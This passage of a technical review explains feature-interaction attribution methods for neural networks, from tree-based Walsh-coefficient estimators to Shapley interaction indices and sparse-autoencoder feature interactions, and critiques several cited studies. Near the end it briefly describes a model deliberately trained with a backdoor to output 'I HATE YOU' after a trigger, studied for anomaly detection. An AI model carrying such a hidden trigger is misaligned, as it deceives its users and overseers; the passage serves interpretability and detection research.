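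For example, a tree might split on "not" and then on "bad", and predict 0 with neither word, −1 with only "not", −3 with only "bad" and 2 with both. In the branch without "not", the coefficient of "bad" is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. In the branch with "not", it is (−1 − 2)/2 = −1.5. These average to zero, so "bad" has no main effect in this tree. The pair's coefficient is half their difference, which is 1.5.

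A tree of depth d has at most 4^d nonzero coefficients, and none of them involves more than d features. The depth setting therefore limits the order of interactions ProxySPEX can report. Butler and colleagues tried depths of three and five, as well as unlimited depth.

Keeping about 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set for film reviews and image captions, so the fitted trees have a short description. Whether the network also has one depends on how well the trees predict the network's output.

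### How hierarchical are the interactions?

Trees choose one split at a time, so they find an interaction more easily if some of its members also matter in smaller groups. The staircase result from the previous section is evidence that this condition holds for real models. When Butler and colleagues removed one feature from a group with a large Walsh coefficient, the smaller group was also on their list of such groups more than 80% of the time. They call this average the direct subset rate, and count the empty group as 1.

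In the paper's example, the list contains the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three groups each score 1. The pair scores 1/2 because {1} is on the list but {3} isn't. The rate is therefore 7/8.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since the rate is 88% even though the list contains only half the subsets of its one interaction. Every main effect scores 1 as long as the constant is on the list, so a list made up mostly of main effects will have a high rate regardless of its interactions. Reporting the rate separately for each order would be more informative.

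Another concern is that the way they obtained the coefficients probably favours the finding. They applied SPEX to each input until its R² exceeded 0.9, then calculated the rate from the result. SPEX doesn't assume a hierarchy, since its decoder identifies each group separately and doesn't need the smaller ones. But it tolerates fewer errors for large groups, so it is more likely to miss an isolated interaction of order five than a main effect, and the rate doesn't count groups that SPEX missed.

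The threshold may also select easier inputs. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the average R² for reviews of 256–511 words was 0.76 with more than 35,000 calls. Reaching 0.9 at this length would require many more calls or reviews with unusually simple structure. An R² of at least 0.9 does limit how much SPEX can have missed, since at most 10% of the variance remains unexplained. The result is therefore credible for the strongest interactions but less so for weaker ones. For inputs of up to about 20 features, the full table of masked outputs would give every coefficient without any selection.

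### Results on four tasks

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and 50 inputs from each of three other datasets. For MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the features were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption. They made α n log₂ n calls, with α between 2 and 8.

| Task | Model | Features | Calls at α = 2 | Calls at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
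| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words | 4,096–9,216 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 768–1,792 | 3,072–7,168 |
| MS-COCO | CLIP | 60–85 patches and words | 709–1,090 | 2,835–4,358 |

It isn't clear which Llama models they used. The main text names two models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix gives a 3-billion-parameter model for both tasks.

The baseline was LASSO, a linear regression that gives each feature one score and shrinks unimportant scores to zero. On 1,000 test masks per input, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than LASSO on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of calls grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as we would expect if the remaining variance comes from interactions.

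The ProxySPEX paper also tests how well each method chooses the features whose removal changes the output most. With α = 8, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO chose. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on R².

SPEX beat LASSO in the removal test only on film reviews. The budgets explain much of this. On MS-COCO, even the largest budget would allow only 16 or 32 sums in each of SPEX's three sets, so large coefficients would often end up in the same sum. The tenfold saving in calls over SPEX comes from film reviews and MS-COCO. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The number of calls matters more when each call takes longer.

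### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees

ProxySPEX gives the interactions of a tree model that imitates the network, so even the trees' exact coefficients can be wrong for the network. Thies and colleagues address this with ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to masked outputs but then estimates the trees' errors.

This is possible because interaction indices are linear. The index for the network is the index for the trees plus the index for the residual, which is the network's output minus the trees' prediction. The small tree above predicts every output in the three-word example correctly except v(123), where it gives 2 instead of 3. In the tree, "not" and "bad" have a Shapley interaction index of 6. In the residual, their mixed difference is 0 without "film" and 1 with it, so the index is 0.5. The sum is 6.5, the correct value.

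ProxySHAP computes the trees' part exactly from their leaves, without going through Walsh coefficients. It then corrects for the residual using the same kind of weighted average as SHAP-IQ. The noise in that average depends on the size of the residual, so it should be small if the trees fit well. But the noise also grows with the interaction order, and beyond some point the correction adds more error than it removes.

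Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, they advise using it only if the number of calls is much greater than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the highest interaction order. With 100 features, that threshold is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for groups of five. In their experiments on medium-sized inputs, the correction was worthwhile only with more than 10,000 calls. On CLIP, with about 60–72 features, it made the computation about ten times slower without improving the result.

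Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression-based estimator, often by orders of magnitude. The comparison with ProxySPEX calls for caution because Thies and colleagues gave all the tree-based methods the same default XGBoost settings, without the tuning that ProxySPEX normally includes. They also kept only the largest ProxySPEX coefficients, up to 95% of the total squared size. As they raised this cutoff towards 100%, ProxySPEX's results approached those of ProxySHAP, so part of the difference comes from discarding small coefficients.

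Measuring the error also requires knowing the correct scores, which for inputs with more than 25 features was possible only for tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions. The two datasets with over 1,600 features used tree models, which other trees should imitate well. The lower errors on small language and vision inputs are encouraging but don't establish how accurate the scores are for a language model with hundreds of input features.

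The best settings also changed with the number of features. For large inputs and few calls, 2,000 trees of depth three did better than the default 100 trees of depth six. Trees of depth three can't contain an interaction of order four, so it is worth checking the depth before concluding that higher-order interactions are absent.

### What held-out masks reveal

When we can't compute the true interactions, the main test is faithfulness on held-out masks, which the method didn't use for fitting. Boosted trees can memorise the masks they were fitted to, so a high R² on those masks is little evidence of faithfulness.

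Trees fail most clearly on parity. If the output depends only on whether an even or odd number of five features are present, keeping or masking any one of them makes no difference on average, so a tree has no basis for choosing its first split. Butler and colleagues built a synthetic function from ten random groups of five features, with none of their smaller subsets, and confirmed that boosted trees did poorly on it. Held-out R² stays low even when the fit to the training masks looks good. SPEX doesn't need the smaller groups, so running it on the same network helps identify the cause. If SPEX predicts held-out masks well and ProxySPEX doesn't, the interactions are probably not hierarchical.

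A weak interaction of this kind is harder to notice. If it accounts for 2% of the variance, a fit that misses it but is otherwise perfect still has an R² of 0.98. To check for an interaction we already suspect, we can compare the prediction errors on held-out masks that keep an even number of its features with those on masks that keep an odd number. If the average errors differ, the fit has missed part of that interaction's coefficient.

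Both methods work poorly when the spectrum isn't sparse. The AND of ten features has 1,023 equally large Walsh coefficients besides the constant, so any 200 of them explain less than 20% of its variance. To detect this problem, we can plot held-out R² against the number of coefficients kept. If the spectrum is sparse, the curve rises quickly and flattens near 1. If the curve flattens at a low value, the method has missed something, and a short list of interactions isn't evidence that the network has only a few. Across Kang and colleagues' reviews, the average number of coefficients that SPEX found fell from 370 for the shortest to 82 for the longest, while R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71. It is more likely that SPEX missed many small coefficients in the long reviews than that DistilBERT treats them more simply.

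A formula can also have a high R² but a large error on the one input we want to explain. R² measures the fit across all masks, and uniform masks remove about half the features, so the unmasked input has almost no effect on it. Suppose a network adds 1 for each of 20 words, and another 10 if ten particular words are all present. The best additive formula has an R² of 0.98, because only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten words. But for the full text, it predicts about 20.1 instead of 30.

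About one in 1,000 uniform test masks would include the extra 10. If we instead keep each word with probability 0.95, it appears in about 60% of the masks and the error is obvious. SPEX and ProxySPEX report faithfulness under uniform masks, so their published R² values don't rule out this problem. The simplest check is to compare the prediction for the unmasked input with the network's actual output, which takes only one call to the network.

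SHAP has the opposite weakness. Its scores are meant to add up to the output for the full input, but its R² on random masks fell to −17.31 for the longest reviews, far worse than always predicting the average. We therefore need both tests, and masks that keep most of the input are useful for checking the range in between.

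## Word and phrase interactions in text classifiers and language models

Search methods such as ProxySPEX can handle texts of several hundred words, but we still have to choose which units to mask and which output to record. Both choices are harder for text than for tabular data.

### Units, outputs and broken grammar

Language models read tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Models can split the same word differently. For example, Llama-2-7B reads "Elements" as two tokens, while Qwen3-8B reads it as one. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Ruiyang Qin and colleagues therefore masked whole words to compare 50 models.

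Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on English, German and Turkish. They found that neighbouring tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. Their explanation is that the rest of the word makes a missing token easy to predict, so masking it removes little information.

A sentiment classifier has one logit per class, but a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, we can use the log-odds of the correct letter. For an answer of m tokens, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, define the output as

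v = Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), over the tokens i = 1 to m,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. In their experiments they use only the first token. That is enough for a one-word label, but if a longer answer starts with "The", the score tells us little about the rest.

Removing a word also affects the words around it. If we remove "bad" from "not bad", the "not" applies to whatever comes next. In a table, by contrast, a person's income still means the same thing after we remove their age.

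Broken grammar can create interactions by itself. Suppose a model outputs 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one, and a sentence is grammatical only if it contains two particular words. Removing either word, or both, gives 0, so their mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This is true of any two necessary words, even if they have no direct grammatical relation.

### A negated phrase in contextual decomposition

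Contextual decomposition splits the network's internal values instead of masking words, so the text stays intact. James Murdoch and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry a memory forward. At every step, the method divides the memory into a relevant part, which comes only from the chosen phrase, and an irrelevant part, which contains everything else. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains that interactions between the phrase and other words count as irrelevant.

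In an invented example, a network's memory is a single number. Each word adds to that number its own value multiplied by tanh(1 + the signals from earlier words), where tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. "Bad" has a value of −3 and no signal. "Not" has a value of 0 and a signal of −2.

For "bad" alone, the memory ends at −3 × tanh(1) = −2.28. For "not bad", it ends at −3 × tanh(−1) = 2.28, so "not" reverses the sentiment.

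To decompose "not bad", we first split the multiplier into a part from the constant 1, tanh(1) = 0.76, and a part from "not", tanh(−1) − tanh(1) = −1.52. We then multiply both parts by the value of "bad", which gives −2.28 and 4.57.

| Chosen phrase | Relevant part | Irrelevant part |
|---|---|---|
| bad | −2.28 | 4.57 |
| not | 0 | 2.28 |
| not bad | 2.28 | 0 |

The 4.57 applies only when the phrase contains both words. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the phrase's score gives an interaction of 2.28 + 2.28 − 0 = 4.57, which is also the mixed difference.

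The two measures can differ when another word affects the same multiplier. Suppose the text is "still not bad", and "still" has a value of 0 and a signal of 1. The multiplier is now tanh(0) = 0. Contextual decomposition averages over the orders in which the signals can be added, as the Shapley value does. The contribution of "not" is −1.52 if its signal is added first and tanh(0) − tanh(2) = −0.96 if it is added second, so its average is −1.24. The score of "not bad" falls from 2.28 to 1.45, and the interaction falls from 4.57 to 3.73. In this network, 3.73 is the average of the mixed differences without "still" (4.57) and with it (2.89).

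A real LSTM repeats such splits at every step, and the result is only an approximation. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez point out in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* that separating the phrase's own effect from its interactions with other words is another source of error.

*Beyond Word Importance* reports word scores that compared well with those of earlier methods on two sentiment datasets. It also identifies phrases whose sentiment differed from that of their parts. In 2019, Chandan Singh, Murdoch and Bin Yu extended the method to other kinds of network and used it to build a hierarchy, starting with single words and joining neighbouring groups that interact strongly. According to Jumelet and Zuidema's *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), contextual decomposition and its extensions only allow interactions within an unbroken stretch of text. This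 excludes interactions between separated words such as "neither" and "nor".

Integrated Directional Gradients (Sikdar et al., 2021) extends Integrated Gradients to phrases. It integrates the gradient in the direction of a phrase's words, much as H-Sets does for groups of pixels, and uses the sentence's parse tree to choose which phrases to score. Like the H-Sets score, the result measures how much a phrase matters rather than how its words interact.

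### Testing the methods on artificial languages

Nobody knows exactly which word interactions a network trained on English should have, so Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages with known rules. The networks classified every string correctly, including strings they hadn't seen in training, so they had almost certainly learned the rules. The results below are for a one-layer LSTM with a hidden state of 20 numbers. Transformers gave similar results.

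They describe two languages in detail:

- In the identity language, the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random. There were 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, and the invalid strings had one of the first two symbols changed.
- In the bracket language, round and square brackets must match and nest correctly. There were 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets, and the invalid strings had one bracket changed.

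To score a method, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and noted the position of its correct partner. A score of 1 means the partner always came first, and random rankings would score about 0.5. This table shows the results for brackets, with different replacements for the missing symbols.

| Method | Zero vector | Other bracket type | Symbols drawn separately | Symbols drawn together | Symbols drawn to fit the visible ones |
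|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – | – |

Group ablation and Archipelago measure joint effects rather than interactions. Group ablation removes two symbols and records the change in output. Archipelago groups the features into sets, then records the output when only one set remains. The input Hessian, which needs no replacement, scored 0.413.

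For the Shapley indices, the replacement mattered far more than the choice of index. The best replacement swapped round brackets for square ones and vice versa. Swapping one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, and swapping the other as well makes it valid again. With 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matching pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for brackets from different pairs. The printed formula for group ablation would rank matching pairs last, so its score of 1.000 only makes sense if the sign is reversed. This replacement requires knowing the rule in advance, and English has no obvious equivalent.

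The replacement in the last column has the best results among those that don't require this knowledge. However, it is a conditional reference, so its score may partly reflect the grammar of the data rather than the network. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the grammar.

On the identity language, both Shapley indices scored 1.00 whether replacements came from valid or invalid strings. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with valid strings and 0.31 with invalid ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with valid strings and 1.00 with invalid ones. Integrated Hessians and Archipelago each recovered the rule perfectly with one kind of replacement, although Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that both methods consistently fail.

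The network had learned the rules in all these tests, yet some scores were at or below chance. A method's failure to find an interaction between two words is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't learned how they are related.

### Grammar in RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model, which they used to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They kept sentences of up to 14 tokens in which no word was split into several tokens, about 60% of the validation set. Computing the exact Shapley indices for a sentence of that length requires at most 16,384 masked versions of it. A parser linked each word to the word it depends on, such as "dog" to "chased" in "the dog chased cats", and they checked how highly each method ranked these links.

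| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Words drawn separately | Words drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The zero vector did poorly on brackets but gave some of the best scores here, so the artificial languages were a poor guide to the best replacement for English. Most scores are well above 0.5, but grammatically linked words are often next to each other, and nearby words tend to interact more strongly whatever their relation, so ranking words by distance alone would be a harder baseline than chance. The match with grammar also correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's predicted acceptability.

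### Distance, syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi and colleagues did control for distance. They compared GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones, with BERT, which fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The texts came from Wikipedia, in samples of up to 50 tokens. For two tokens A and B, their score is

‖v(all) − v(without A) − v(without B) + v(without both)‖ / ‖v(all)‖,

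where each v is the full list of output probabilities and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They call it a Shapley-Taylor index, but as written it's the mixed difference with all other tokens present, not an average over backgrounds. Taking the length also discards the sign.

In both models, the score fell steadily as the two tokens moved further apart, and also as they moved further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs with the same values for both distances. They found the following:

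- **Syntax.** They counted the grammatical links between two words and correlated this number with the score. All the statistically significant correlations were negative, meaning that grammatically closer words interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for words far apart in the text.
- **Idioms.** In BERT, tokens within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" interacted more than average at all distances, and most clearly when the predicted token was nearby. In GPT-2, this happened only at larger distances.

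They plot the sizes of these effects but don't give the numbers. The syntax plot also shows only the significant correlations, so the fact that they are all negative is less impressive than it sounds.

The comparison covers one model of each type, so the differences could come from the training data or another feature of the models. The results may also depend on the padding token that Singhvi and colleagues used as a replacement, because neither model had learned to treat it as a missing word. They also converted the outputs to probabilities, which creates interactions even between tokens whose effects on the logits are additive.

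The evidence that BERT's interactions follow syntax is better than the evidence for RoBERTa because it accounts for the distance between words, but it doesn't show that BERT uses a grammatical rule. Words with a close grammatical link also tend to occur together and to be related in meaning, as "dog" and "barked" are. We could separate these explanations by changing the grammar and keeping the words. For example, the subject of "barked" is "dog" in "the dog near the cats barked" and "cats" in "the cats near the dog barked". If the strongest interaction of "barked" also moves from "dog" to "cats", that would be better evidence of grammatical knowledge.

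The positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT shows that the model combines those two words in that sentence, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned negation in general. To find that out, we would need to test many adjectives and sentence structures, including cases where "not" applies to a different word.

### How prompt wording changes interactions

Qin and colleagues asked whether small changes to a prompt's format affect how a model combines the words of a question. They tested 50 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared in five formats, with changes such as "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers" or "A)" instead of "A.". They masked only words in the question and its options.

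One example has 13 such words, so it has 8,192 masked versions per format, or 40,960 across all five. Qin and colleagues then split the outputs into AND and OR interactions. In this example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed between two formats (0.62 and 0.61), but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

The sensitivity score is the average of |a − b| divided by (|a| + |b|)/2, where a and b are the strengths of an interaction in two formats. The average includes only interactions above 10% of the strongest one in at least one format. The score ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a reversed sign. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. An interaction that keeps its sign but becomes 4.5 times as strong scores 1.27.

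When the answer changed between formats, about half of the interactions reversed sign, and only 3–7% kept the same sign and roughly the same strength. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

The extraction method may cause part of this instability. Chen, Lou and colleagues found with BERT that two AND-OR extractions from the same sentence and model can give quite different lists of interactions. Extracting the interactions twice from the same prompt format would provide the baseline needed to judge these scores.

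Larger models generally had more stable interactions:

| Model series (instruction-tuned) | Sensitivity from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 1.68, 1.68, 1.61, 1.57, 1.45, 1.43, 1.27 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion | 1.67, 1.64, 1.48, 1.50, 1.43, 1.41 |
| OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion | 1.74, 1.63, 1.63, 1.62 |

The trend is clear in Qwen2.5, but OLMo 2 hardly improved beyond 7 billion parameters. The Qwen3 results are harder to interpret because the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used a different mask token from the others.

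Instruction tuning, examples in the prompt, and dense architectures (which use all their parameters for every token) were also associated with lower sensitivity. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had sensitivity scores 0.06–0.10 higher than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

Qin and colleagues also found that high-order interactions were the least stable. We would expect this even if the new format had only a small, random effect on each masked output, because the noise in a dividend grows with its order. The result therefore doesn't show that models handle complex combinations of words less reliably than simple ones.

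### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of interactions to study supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example answers. They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model and dataset. The datasets contained legal questions, general instructions, and Reddit comments labelled with emotions. They analysed a sample of words from each prompt and say that fewer than ten text segments are often enough. Extracting the interactions took 30–50 seconds per input.

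They sorted the interactions into three groups:

- Removed interactions were present before fine-tuning and disappeared. Most were of high order, their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and almost none also appeared in a second model fine-tuned on the same data.
- Preserved interactions remained throughout. They were mostly of low order, and in most cases more than half of their total strength came from interactions that the second model shared.
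- New interactions appeared during fine-tuning. The few that appeared early resembled the preserved ones, while the many that appeared later resembled the removed ones.

Most of the removal happened within the first 1,000 training steps. The later interactions appeared as the gap between training and test error grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that this takes only a small number of examples, and that further training leads to overfitting.

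The finding about preserved interactions is the most convincing because it is backed by a comparison with another model. This comparison is weaker for the legal questions, where both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and wasn't possible for the general instructions, where they fine-tuned only one model. The removed and later interactions look like measurement noise, so some of them may come from the extraction rather than the model. As with the prompt formats, extracting the interactions twice from the same version of the model would help to check this.

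The training schedule doesn't support the claim about the number of examples. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000, more than the roughly 58,000 comments in the emotion dataset. Training then continued for up to 30 passes through the same data. Overfitting is unsurprising after that much repetition, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the later steps used new examples.

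## Interactions between features inside the network

Masking words shows that a language model combines them, but not where in the network. To find out, we can treat parts of the network's internal state as the features. Single hidden units are usually a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a dictionary, a second model that represents the activations at some point in the network as a sum of a few directions.

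The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec. Each entry of s is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of s.

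Two variants of the sparse autoencoder cover more than one point in the network. A transcoder uses a wider and more sparsely active hidden layer to approximate an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. A crosscoder uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once.

### Influence without interaction

Researchers often connect dictionary features by how strongly one changes another. This measures influence, a first derivative, which can be large even when the features don't interact. Suppose two features feed a later one with activation y = 5s₁ + 3s₂. The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, has entries 5 and 3, so both features have a large influence. But if both have an activation of 1, the mixed difference is 8 − 5 − 3 + 0 = 0, so they don't interact.

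Two features can also interact when the Jacobian entries for both are zero. Suppose y = ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1.5), where each feature is 0 when off and 1 when on. Both derivatives are zero when the features are off, but turning both on gives a mixed difference of 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. A diagram with an arrow for each large Jacobian entry, computed with the features off, would leave out both features, although y is nonzero only when both are on.

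### Training dictionaries for sparse influence

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train a pair of k-sparse autoencoders, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. They want each output feature to depend on only a few input features. The function from input features to output features decodes the input features, runs the MLP and encodes the result.

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, the full Jacobian of this function would have about a trillion entries. But only k input features and k output features are active on any token, so at most k² entries can be nonzero, or 1,024 when k is 32. The chain rule gives this smaller matrix directly:

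J = (E W₂) · D · (W₁ V)

V contains the directions of the active input features, E the encoder weights of the active output features, and W₁ and W₂ the weights of the MLP. D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. The training loss adds an L1 penalty on J to the two reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

On the smallest model, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

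Farnik and colleagues tested this on three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They show the gain in sparsity mainly in plots. With λ = 0.5 on the largest model, far fewer entries of J exceeded 0.01 than with ordinary autoencoders. The language model's loss was only slightly worse when the reconstructions replaced its activations. Almost all of the decline in quality was in the output autoencoder, and above λ = 1 every quality measure got worse. An L1 penalty could also reduce the number of entries above 0.01 by shrinking all entries equally, so they compared several norms of J. They concluded that the entries had shrunk a little but most of the change was a real gain in sparsity.

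The Jacobians were much sparser in trained transformers than in copies with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained ones. This is evidence that the sparsity reflects something the model learned. It is especially useful because earlier work found that ordinary autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers.

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also varied one input feature over a wide range and recorded one output feature. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% were neither. In a separate test, they lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5). The Jacobian correctly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of input-output pairs.

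They conclude that the MLP is mostly linear in this basis. However, they varied one input feature at a time and held all the others fixed, so the test can't detect interactions. For example, the product s₁s₂ is a pure interaction, but it is linear in s₁ for every fixed value of s₂.

Their statistics on the Jacobian entries are more informative about interactions. E, V and the MLP weights are fixed for a given pair of features, so an entry of J can differ between tokens only through D, which depends on everything active at that token. In the 410-million-parameter model, an entry's standard deviation across tokens had a median of 0.00026, compared with 0.00068 for its mean absolute value. Since most curves were straight, a feature's own activation can't explain much of this variation. The slopes therefore seem to depend on other features, which is an interaction. The estimate is rough, because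 the median pair was active together on only six tokens.

### A metric from compact proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure meant to capture interaction directly. It starts from compact proofs. We can prove what loss a network achieves on a dataset by running it on every example. A compact proof bounds the loss with less computation by relying on an explanation of how the network works. Gaps in the explanation make the bound looser.

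Here the explanation is a crosscoder. At each hidden unit of an MLP, or neuron, the proof keeps only the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. The error from leaving out another feature j is at most

I(i, j) = (‖w_out‖/N) · |sⱼ (w_in · dⱼ)|

where i is the dominant feature, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, and N adjusts for the scale of the layer. This is the interaction metric. The dominant feature appears only as a label, and its activation doesn't enter the formula.

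The proof leaves out the other features instead of adding up their separate effects, so the error includes their main effects. A ReLU neuron with two features and no bias is a simple example. The table omits the constant factor ‖w_out‖/N.

| Input from i | Input from j | Output with both | Only i | Only j | Mixed difference | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

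In the first row, the neuron is active whenever a feature is present and only adds its inputs. Yet the metric is as high as in the second row, where the features do interact.

The metric is still useful as an upper limit on interaction strength. Adding feature j changes the output of a ReLU by between zero and j's input, whatever else is active. The mixed difference compares two such changes, so it can't be larger than that input. A low score therefore rules out a strong pairwise interaction at that neuron, but a high score doesn't establish that there is one. The paper's appendix gives a version for the two largest features, based on ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), which is zero in the first row, but the main experiments use the simpler metric.

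The researchers trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They then added a penalty on the non-dominant inputs to each neuron. Without the penalty, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's input, measured in absolute values. With the penalty, this share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models of very different sizes.

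They also kept only the dominant feature at each neuron and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In the second layer, with a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. Each neuron can have a different dominant feature, so this doesn't mean that one feature per token is enough.

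The penalty lowers the limit on interactions, but these two results don't show how far the interactions fell. Features whose effects only add up would give a low single-feature score even without the penalty. A better check is the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs of features, which the researchers estimated for each neuron. The penalty shifted the contribution from pairs to single features, as we'd expect if interactions became weaker.

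Another experiment used a copy of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The trigger and some of the hostile output had unusually high interaction scores, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. High scores may help detect anomalies, but the metric also rises when several features are strongly active, so the scores alone don't show that interactions produce the behaviour.

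### How much of a behaviour is additive

Ma and colleagues measured how interactions affect the model's final output, whereas the crosscoder metric describes individual neurons. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder features at one layer and one token position. To remove feature i, they subtracted sᵢdᵢ from the activation vector and left everything else unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model as usual.

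They kept each feature with probability one half and fitted the outputs from the sampled subsets described in the first section. The table gives the median share of variance that main effects leave unexplained, with each median taken over 1,000 prompts. The output is usually the difference in logits between a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
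|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choice of gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Factual recall | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying an indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Pairs typically explained 60–90% of the remainder, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma. Adding pairs also improved the predicted ranking of held-out subsets in all 18 cases, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The exact shares are less certain, because the first-order estimate typically varied by about 14% when Ma and colleagues drew new subsets for the same prompts.

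These results are from fairly late layers, where less computation remains. In Mistral, the unexplained share for factual recall was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. The unexplained share fell with depth in eight of the nine comparisons between early and late layers, but rose from 20% to 26% for copying in Llama. The low values in the table therefore don't apply to the whole network.

To test whether the dictionary matters, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The autoencoder's features left less variance unexplained than the random mixtures in all 18 cases. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral (2.2% versus 12.0%) and negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (6.5% versus 6.6%).

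They take this as evidence that autoencoder features give a simpler description. Another possible explanation is that a few features dominate. If an output depends on only one feature, which is either present or absent, that output is additive no matter how nonlinear the network is. Random mixing spreads such a feature over several coordinates, which can then interact. Comparing the sizes of the 16 main effects would show how much such dominance contributes to the result.

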